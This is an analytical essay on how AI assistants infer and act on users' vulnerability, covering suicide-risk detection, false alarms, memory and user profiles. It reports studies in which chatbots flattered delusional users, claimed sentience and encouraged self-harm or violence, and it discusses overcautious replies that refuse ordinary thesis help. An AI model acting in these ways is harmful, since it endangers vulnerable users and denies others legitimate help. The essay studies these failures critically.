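Bye and Kuhlmann call their paper theoretical, and the steps have very uneven support. For the first step, they can cite OpenAI's written rule that the model should discourage emotional reliance. But in one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user asks whether it is okay to develop romantic feelings for the model, and the approved reply doesn't presume that the user is confused. In it, the model says the feelings are okay as long as they don't harm the user's relationships or make the user withdraw from what matters to them.

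Their main example of the second step is the retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which they say affected an estimated 800,000 users. They argue that commentators treated the users' protests as evidence of dependency when they should have asked what the users were losing. Some commentators may have done so, but OpenAI had treated users as customers rather than patients when it restored the same model for paying users after an earlier outcry.

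A user's objection to the label may be a symptom of the risk, but it can still be evidence that the label is wrong. The invented classifier flagged 9,000 users correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so 15.4 percent of the flagged users were at risk. Suppose that half of the flagged users at risk say they are fine when asked, as do 95 percent of the others (these figures are also invented). Then 4,500 denials come from people at risk and 47,025 from people who aren't. A denial should therefore nearly halve the estimated chance that a flagged user is at risk, from 15.4 to 8.7 percent.

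A denial should increase suspicion only if people with the condition deny it more often than people without it. Someone with a fixed delusion will usually say they aren't deluded, but so will nearly everyone else, so the denial is almost no evidence either way. An assistant that becomes more worried whenever a user disagrees with it is therefore usually making the mistake that Bye and Kuhlmann describe.

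There is some evidence for the third step. Bye and Kuhlmann cite experiments in which people who used AI expected, correctly, that others would think them less competent and motivated. That could make people secretive, but the experiments concerned being thought lazy or incapable, not being thought attached to a machine. The interviews in which users described rewording their messages or moving to another chatbot are more relevant. The design evidence is mixed. Routing emotional messages to another model is a deliberate choice about users, but limits on long conversations also have an ordinary explanation, which the paper mentions, that conversations cost more to process as they get longer.

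Bye and Kuhlmann assert the last step without naming any regulator or company that has cited the rarity of personal AI use as evidence against it. They cite Dohnány and colleagues for this loop, but that paper mainly discusses a different one, in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's beliefs. Personal AI use is also not rare. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) cite surveys in which 16 percent of American adults had used AI for companionship and 52 percent of teenagers regularly did.

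The argument still supports requiring institutions to count both kinds of error, including the harm of dismissing people who were right about themselves. Bye and Kuhlmann accept crisis intervention and safeguards against clearly evidenced harms. They compare AI with addictive medicines, where most patients don't become dependent and doctors screen individuals instead of presuming everyone is compromised. But an assistant can't screen individuals without making inferences about them, so their remedy relies on the kind of judgement their argument gives reason to distrust.

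### What it costs to miss the signs

The case for intervening rests on people whom chatbots failed badly. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some came through a support group and some had appeared in news stories. A language model sorted the messages into 28 categories, and its labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

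Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. The chatbots flattered or excessively agreed with them in more than 80 percent of replies, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users described violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. That user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

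The study can't show how common such cases are, because the researchers selected logs that contained delusions. It also can't show what the chatbots caused. For example, declarations of romantic interest preceded longer conversations, but people who are already absorbed may both declare love and keep writing.

The logs are still a serious problem for the view that users should simply be believed. Many of these people would presumably have rejected a warning at the time, but some later reported that they had been harmed. Respecting their testimony means taking those later reports into account as well as what they said at the time.

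Dohnány and colleagues explain how such a spiral could develop. A user voices a suspicion and the chatbot agrees, which strengthens the user's belief, and the stronger belief then shapes the chatbot's next reply. They ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of a small OpenAI model played an employee with some degree of paranoia and another played a chatbot. Each one's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that the model can amplify paranoia in its input, but the experiment involved no people, and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Two of the researchers also report seeing similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics.

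If a chatbot's agreement drives the spiral, a provider can do a good deal about it by training the model to agree less with everyone, which doesn't require guessing who is ill. The provider does need a label to offer help that would be out of place in most conversations, such as asking whether someone has slept this week.

It can also be dangerous for an assistant to forget between chats that a user seemed at risk. In tests of Claude, Common Sense Media (2026) found that testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking in one chat could still get detailed information about harmful substances by opening another. This is the best argument for keeping a label across chats.

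The courts may soon have to judge such failures. In November 2025, according to Moore and colleagues, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. Although the lawsuits' allegations are not findings, the lawsuits and the letter put pressure on companies to intervene more often. A provider that misses a suicidal user may face a lawsuit, while one that shows thousands of unnecessary helpline numbers faces irritated customers. Bye and Kuhlmann are right that fear of liability can lead a company to ignore the downside of unnecessary interventions, but that doesn't mean this downside is larger than that of missing a suicidal user.

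### Many small alarms or many severe restrictions

Let *p* be the share of flagged users who are really at risk, *b* the average benefit of the response to them, and *c* its average harm to everyone else who is flagged. The response does more good than harm if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

The invented classifier wrongly flags 5.5 people for each one it flags correctly. To do more good than harm overall, the response to a flag therefore has to help a user at risk more than 5.5 times as much as it harms a user who isn't.

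Suppose showing a helpline number prevents one suicide attempt for every 1,000 people at risk who see it. Preventing that attempt also means showing the number to 5,500 people who don't need it. If each takes five seconds to dismiss it, together they lose less than eight hours, and hardly anyone would think that too much time to spend preventing a suicide attempt.

Suppose that locking the account works ten times as well, preventing one attempt for every 100 people at risk. To prevent that one attempt, the provider locks out 550 people who were in no danger, some of whom have nobody else to talk to, and 99 who were in danger but gained nothing. Some people might get worse after losing their only confidant, which could cancel out the benefit of the prevented attempt. A restriction this severe needs a far more accurate flag, or direct evidence such as an explicit statement of intent.

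False alarms are a mild harm only if they are occasional. If a classifier wrongly flagged a user on 5 percent of nights, someone who wrote every night would get about 18 helpline messages a year. A novelist or someone who talks in dark metaphors would get far more, and might learn to write more guardedly, which could make it harder for the assistant to recognize if they were ever in danger.

The inequality also leaves out fairness. It would allow a provider to restrict a few people heavily if enough others gained a little, and Feinberg's rule against overriding voluntary choices exists partly to prevent this. The calculation is a reasonable guide to when to offer a helpline number or ask a clarifying question. To lock an account or call a relative, the provider needs both a favourable total and a reason to think that this particular person is in grave danger and can't make the decision freely.

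### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave, though OpenAI says they don't yet fully follow it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 mostly added rules for teenagers, along with guidance on matters such as false premises. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is a long document that relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. The table compares what a model should assume about a user under each document.

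| Assumption | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 18 if the company is unsure | An adult, unless there are signs otherwise; no guessing from inconclusive clues |
| Fragility | No diagnosing or patronising; special guidance for signs of self-harm, delusion or mania | Suggests professional help by default, but users can switch this off if there are no signs of risk |
| Intent | Outright refusal if the user states an illicit purpose; otherwise, usually the safe part of an answer | Good faith for ordinary questions, with more caution as the possible harm grows |

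OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to start by assuming that users mean well. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed assuming the best intentions as one of the model's default behaviours. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives an example from Anthropic's constitution. If someone asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, Claude should assume that the person wants to stay safe, but it should hesitate if the person asks for instructions for making the gas.

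Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them, which lets Claude decide without labelling the individual. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the potential harm is so grave, but it can answer others even if most senders mean ill, because the potential harm is slight. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to generally favour the user's autonomy.

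OpenAI's rules against presumption are unusually specific. In one example, a user wearing traditional dress on video asks for dinner recipes. The model should ask which cuisines they like rather than suggest dishes from the culture their clothes imply. In another, the model helps with algebra without remarking that the television must be distracting. Applied consistently, these rules would also stop an assistant from telling the doctoral student, unasked, that she seems to be a perfectionist.

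The companies differ most over age. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes the instructions for adults as balancing safety, helpfulness and user autonomy, and adds safeguards for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) puts teenagers' safety first, even where it conflicts with other goals. How much a user's own wishes count therefore depends on a single guess about their age.

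Treating uncertain cases as teenagers is defensible, because the restrictions are moderate and an adult can usually get them lifted. It is less defensible for adults who can't verify their age or have good reason not to submit a selfie. Both companies also make the opposite error of treating teenagers as adults. ChatGPT kept testers in the adult version even when they said they were 13, and Common Sense Media found that Claude's age checks were inconsistent and that users could get around them by starting a new chat.

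OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can override them. The rules against patronising users and making unrequested personal remarks have the lowest rank, so context alone can override them. The rule against relationships that undermine a user's desire for human company has the highest rank, and no user can override it. Even an informed adult who prefers an AI companion to friends cannot consent to such a relationship. This is hard paternalism, unless one sees the rule as a limit on what OpenAI is willing to sell. Such a user can still go to a companion app, though Bye and Kuhlmann warn that the companies behind these apps engineer attachment for profit.

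## How should an assistant use what it infers about a user?

A provider can decide what its assistant assumes about users at the start of a chat, but it must also decide what the assistant does when a message suggests something new about a user. Researchers have tested several of these choices on models, but hardly any on people.

### What she said, or what kind of person she is

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, tested whether models explain distress differently when a post states which group the writer belongs to. They took social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts that didn't mention the writer's identity, and added one sentence at the start, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White". Six models replied to every version.

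The models recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources about equally often for majority and marginalised groups, but some explained the writer's distress differently depending on the writer's identity. One post mentioned recent surgery, worries about rent and trouble in a relationship. A model's reply referred to "financial worries" when the writer was White, but replaced that phrase with "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed immigrants' distress to their being immigrants in 14 percent of replies on one set of posts and 34 percent on another. For majority identities, no model did this in more than 1.1 percent of replies. The model may sometimes have been right, but the writers hadn't given this as a cause, and someone who reads such an explanation may come to believe it.

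*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of telling a model what a message is and telling it how to respond. Eight models received posts about suicide or self-harm with a label for the post, a response protocol developed with clinicians, both, or neither. With the label alone, the models that refused most often refused less. But on the main set of posts, four of the eight also produced more replies with at least one problem, such as an irrelevant helpline. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of such replies rose from 55.5 to 71.8 percent. The protocol alone reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons, and adding the label to it made little further difference.

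Another language model scored these replies, using a checklist from the same research group, so the results don't show that anyone would have been better off. They do suggest that an assistant can respond well to a worrying message without first classifying its author. A similar protocol nearly eliminated the unsupported explanations in the identity experiment. But it also made models mention identity less in general, which could be a loss for someone whose distress is about discrimination.

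Ignoring the user's circumstances isn't safe either. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. A judge model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without a profile of the user and then with one. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, heavy debts and little support, the typical rating fell from 5 to 3 when the judge had the profile. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question raised the rating only to almost 4. The researchers hadn't checked the judge's ratings against those of human experts.

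Other benchmarks also make safety depend on the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines an answer as unsafe for a specific user if it is safe for the general population but puts a particular group at risk. In *PSG-Agent* (2025), the correct safety judgement on a request can change with the user's profile.

These findings are compatible if the assistant uses facts about users rather than sorting them into types. It needs information about someone's $15,000 of credit card debt before it recommends an investment, but it doesn't need to classify her as "vulnerable". People also seem to know which facts are relevant. Kempermann's team asked regular users which five facts they would most likely mention, and asked professionals which five were most important for safe advice. On health questions, the two lists shared an average of 4.5 facts.

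### Asking or guessing

Models have tended to guess what a user means rather than ask. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models factual questions with more than one possible meaning, such as "Who played Annie?" (there are several film versions). Most of the models recognised the majority of these questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. When the task was to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time. They asked even less when given background passages. A stored user profile might have the same effect, by making a message seem clearer than it is.

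Telling a model to ask questions has drawbacks too. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer ambiguous questions from a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. The table gives averages per conversation under three sets of instructions. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

| Instructions | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Length in turns | Clean conversations |
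|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 4.20 | 24.6% |
| Detailed advice on when and how to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 2.10 | 39.5% |

The study probably understates the harm of guessing about people, because its simulated user corrected every wrong assumption. Real users can't correct an assumption they don't notice, as when the doctoral student got a beginner's account of regression and took it to be complete. But the study didn't cover crisis topics, and repeated questions are worse when they are about suicide than when they are about a film.

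A reasonable rule is for the assistant to ask what a user means when the possible meanings call for very different responses. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a sample instruction like this: "Clarify only when the answer depends on safety-relevant missing information." Under this rule, the assistant would ask the student what she means by "done", but not whether she wants British or American spelling. Some of the users Tang and colleagues interviewed also wanted the assistant to ask a question before refusing.

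After asking a user a question, the assistant has to respond to the answer. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), a model conducted ten practice interviews and asked about self-harm in nine. In six interviews, it changed the subject without acknowledging what the patient had disclosed. After one patient said "I just get tired of everything sometimes", it asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar answer spent six consecutive turns on the patient's outlook, hopelessness and access to means of self-harm.

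### Steps or a switch

Clinicians usually raise their level of concern in steps. One professional told Tang and colleagues that she asks whether a person has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means, and that each yes makes her more concerned. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes four levels of severity and what a clinician would do at each.

| Level | What the person writes | Clinical response |
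|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Mentions suicide without signs of personal risk | Make sure resources are available |
| Ideation | Wishes not to exist, but has no plan | Talk directly, plan for safety, follow up |
| Behaviour | Considers methods or has access to means | Prompt evaluation, less access to means |
| Attempt | Describes a recent attempt or an immediate plan | Emergency care |

A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into these levels, and the researchers compared automated systems' ratings with his. They used the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases found and is 1 for a perfect system. OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, scoring 0.86. When it had to identify the exact level, its average score fell to 0.395 because it chose the most severe level too often. Language models given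 the psychiatrist's definitions reached 0.562.

The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and the prompt and rated all the posts, which may have favoured the prompted models. Even with that possible advantage, a score of 0.562 is too low to trust a model to choose between asking a friendly question and calling an ambulance after reading one message. An assistant can compensate by starting with the mildest adequate step and using the user's answer to decide on the next.

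Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, built a system with some of these steps for the health company Sword Health. A small classifier flags a message, and a second model checks whether the risk is real or only a figure of speech. The assistant receives instructions for responding only after that check. In simulated conversations with GPT-5-chat, the estimated chance that psychologists would find the response proportionate rose from 63 to 88 percent.

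The detection part caught 88 percent of risky posts and wrongly flagged 6 percent of safe ones when tested on real Reddit posts. At the same rates, the invented population of a million users, 10,000 of them at risk, would produce 8,800 correct flags and 59,400 wrong ones. Even if each flag is checked twice, the assistant therefore still needs a response that does little harm to someone who is only tired.

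An assistant that escalates in steps can still mistake the student's irritation at its questions for another warning sign, so each step up should require new evidence of a plan, intent or means.

### One conversation or many

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without being asked, and 52 percent contained psychological insights about the user. Most of the memories (84 percent) were directly grounded in what the user had said.

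An assistant that forgets everything can't carry old guesses into new conversations, but, as the tests of Claude showed, it also loses earlier signs of suicidal thinking. However, *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that stored personal context can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. For example, an assistant that remembers a user as a nurse may assume she is asking about an overdose for work.

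How long an assistant keeps an inference should depend on what the inference is for. Several ChatGPT users interviewed by Monteiro and colleagues wanted inferences to expire once the task was over, and one complained that the system treated a single mention as "a large core memory". An estimate of how much statistics someone knows could expire with the task, while a note about suicidal thoughts might need to last for days or weeks.

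The wording of the note also matters. An assistant that reads only "at risk" in the next conversation has a category but no way to check it. "On 3 May she wrote that she was done; when asked, she said she meant the chapter" records what happened, including her answer. No study has compared the two kinds of note, but the second makes it harder for the assistant to treat one bad night as a lasting trait.

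### Correcting the record

Recommendation systems are ahead of assistants in letting people edit what a system has inferred about them. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a film viewer's profile is a short text, and she can delete a dislike that was wrongly inferred. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a working system that gives such edits lasting priority over its own inferences. An assistant would need the same rule. Otherwise, if a student deleted the label "anxious", the assistant could infer it again from the next week's messages.

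*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) warns that readable profiles can expose sensitive preferences, which is a particular danger if a partner or parent can open the account. People's approval of a profile is also poor evidence that it is useful. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendations that found only a weak relation between how well people thought a profile represented them and how well it worked.

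Deleting a note about a user's taste in films is harmless, but deleting one about a suicide plan may not be. Even if a user can't remove a safety note immediately, the provider could let her add her own explanation and see when the note expires.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some of these rights. It defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their health, preferences or behaviour, so storing the note "seems depressed" about a user would count. People can ask for a copy of their data, have inaccurate data corrected and object to some kinds of profiling. Health data needs a stronger legal basis than most other data, such as explicit consent.

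The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing an account might be significant enough, but getting a simpler explanation of regression almost certainly isn't, so the rules are weakest for the inferences that users are least likely to notice. Where the GDPR allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. The right to correction is also much easier to use for a date of birth than for a label like "fragile", because no official record can settle whether someone is fragile.

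### The trouble with showing people their labels

Users need to see an inference to correct it, but they may then adopt it as a label. Cortiñas-Lorenzo, Lindley and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, discuss this problem for workplace systems that identify who knows about what. They compare these systems to a distorting mirror and argue that people may accept the distorted picture as true. Their paper is conceptual, but the reactions that Monteiro and colleagues recorded make the concern plausible. One participant in that study, told that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Another said the tool was like "a lens or a prism back into my own life". Participants rated 77 percent of the inferences about themselves as accurate.

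These users may have learned something true, or they may have accepted a description that would fit many people. The study didn't test which of these happened, or whether anyone changed afterwards. Letting people delete wrong labels wouldn't remove the danger, because they would tend to keep the roughly accurate ones, which are the most likely to influence them.

Suppose an assistant has inferred that a student takes criticism badly. The provider could show her that classification, show her only how it changes the assistant's responses, or ask her how she prefers to receive criticism.

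| Design | What the student sees | What she can change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the category | "You seem sensitive to criticism." | The inference | She comes to believe it |
| Show the consequence | "I've left out the smaller criticisms. Do you want them?" | The treatment | She guesses the category, or a wrong inference survives and affects something else |
| Ask for a preference | "How blunt should I be about this chapter?" | The treatment, before it starts | Her choice goes out of date, or she doesn't know what would help |

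Nobody has compared these three designs on users of an assistant. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a study of software that adapts how it asks people for input, all three participants liked the idea of adjusting their own profile with sliders. That sample is too small to settle the matter, but sliders take little work to add and don't require a theory of the user's character.

The assistant should probably ask the user what tone and difficulty she prefers, since she usually knows best what she wants. If it departs from her choice, it should tell her what it changed. Her preference is a weaker guide when she may be in danger, since someone planning suicide may prefer that nobody asks. When an inference leads to a restricted account or an alert to another person, the user needs to see both the category and the evidence, because she can't contest the decision without them. The risk that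 she adopts the label is worth taking in these cases. It may also be small, since the German DISCOVER trial detected no lasting harm from a single message about depression.

### Three replies to "done"

An assistant that labels the doctoral student when she writes that she is "done" might reply:

> "It sounds like you're in crisis, and I'm worried about you. I can't work on your thesis right now. Please call a helpline or talk to someone you trust."

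In this reply, the assistant states a guess as a fact. If she is only tired, she loses her editor and learns that using certain words makes the assistant stop helping. If she is suicidal, the assistant has given her a referral but ended the conversation without finding out whether she is in immediate danger.

An assistant that ignores the risk might write:

> "Congratulations on finishing! Your second section repeats the first, so I'd cut its opening three paragraphs. Do you want me to fix the footnotes too?"

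Congratulating her is the reply she wants if the chapter is finished, which is the most likely meaning, but it is also a guess. If she meant that she wanted to die, she would have to correct a cheerful assistant, and she may not try.

The third reply asks and stays useful:

> "Do you mean the chapter's done, or that you've had enough? If you've had enough, are you having any thoughts of suicide? If you are, I'd like you to tell me, and we'll leave the thesis for now. You can also call or text 988 in the US at any time. As for the chapter, your second section repeats the first, so I'd cut its opening three paragraphs."

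Here the assistant asks about the ambiguous word instead of describing her state of mind. It mentions suicide plainly, which the research on asking about suicide suggests is unlikely to put the idea in her head. It gives her the helpline number as well as the help she asked for. Its criticism is as direct as in the second reply, so she has no reason to think it has started treating her as delicate.

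How the assistant responds to her answer is just as important. If she says she meant the chapter, it should carry on editing and not ask again the next time she is tired. If she writes "does it matter?", it should not work on the footnotes but ask about her intentions and whether she has a plan. If she has already written that she has pills and has chosen a night, the third reply would be too mild, and the assistant should stop editing at once and focus on keeping her safe.

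The third reply has a drawback too, because most students who write "done" have finished something, and some will find a question about suicide absurd. A provider could have the assistant first ask only what "done" means, and mention suicide only if the answer or an earlier message gives some reason to. That would annoy fewer students but miss some who would have answered only the direct question. A randomised trial could show which version is better.

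### What a developer could measure

Tests on simulated users can catch bad replies before release, but automated scoring is still unreliable. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a test in which one model plays a user at some risk of suicide and another judges the chatbot. In early results, the judge gave the top rating 88 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for clinicians. The judge and clinicians agreed least on how well the chatbot had probed the risk, giving the same rating in 41 percent of conversations. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. In a later validation, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians also rated how openly each simulated user disclosed distress, which would let a developer check whether a chatbot does worse with guarded people.

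Tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person would stop confiding in the assistant or call a friend the next day, so developers also need measures from real users.

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat disclosure | Of users who were distressed again after a first response, the share who told the assistant | Logs alone can't distinguish hiding from recovery, so it needs a survey outside the product |
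| Later help-seeking | Ask users weeks later whether they contacted a friend, a professional or a crisis service | People who reply may differ from those who don't, and some would have sought help anyway |
| Answer quality by inferred group | Run the same request with and without the stored inference, and have experts grade both answers blind | An answer can differ for good reasons, so graders must also judge whether it suits the user's real needs |
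| Success of appeals | The share of contested inferences that the provider reverses, by type and by group | People who never appeal are missing |

Of these measures, repeat disclosure is the closest to a direct test of whether users have started to hide things from the assistant. The provider should compare it between users who were randomly assigned different responses, because people in more distress may disclose more often whatever the assistant does.

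Answer quality is the easiest to measure, since the provider doesn't have to wait for users to change. The experiment that added "I'm an immigrant" to otherwise identical posts is a good model. A provider could test the notes its system writes in the same way, by inserting "seems anxious" or "beginner" into the stored profile and checking the answers for missing criticism, missing steps or unnecessary refusals.

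Appeals need the most careful interpretation because many misclassified users may never appeal. Suppose a provider moves 1,000 adults to teen accounts by mistake, 100 of them appeal and 95 succeed. The success rate is 95 percent, but 905 adults are still in the wrong accounts. The provider could estimate how many adults are still misclassified by inviting a random sample of users who never appealed to verify their age, and asking those who decline why.
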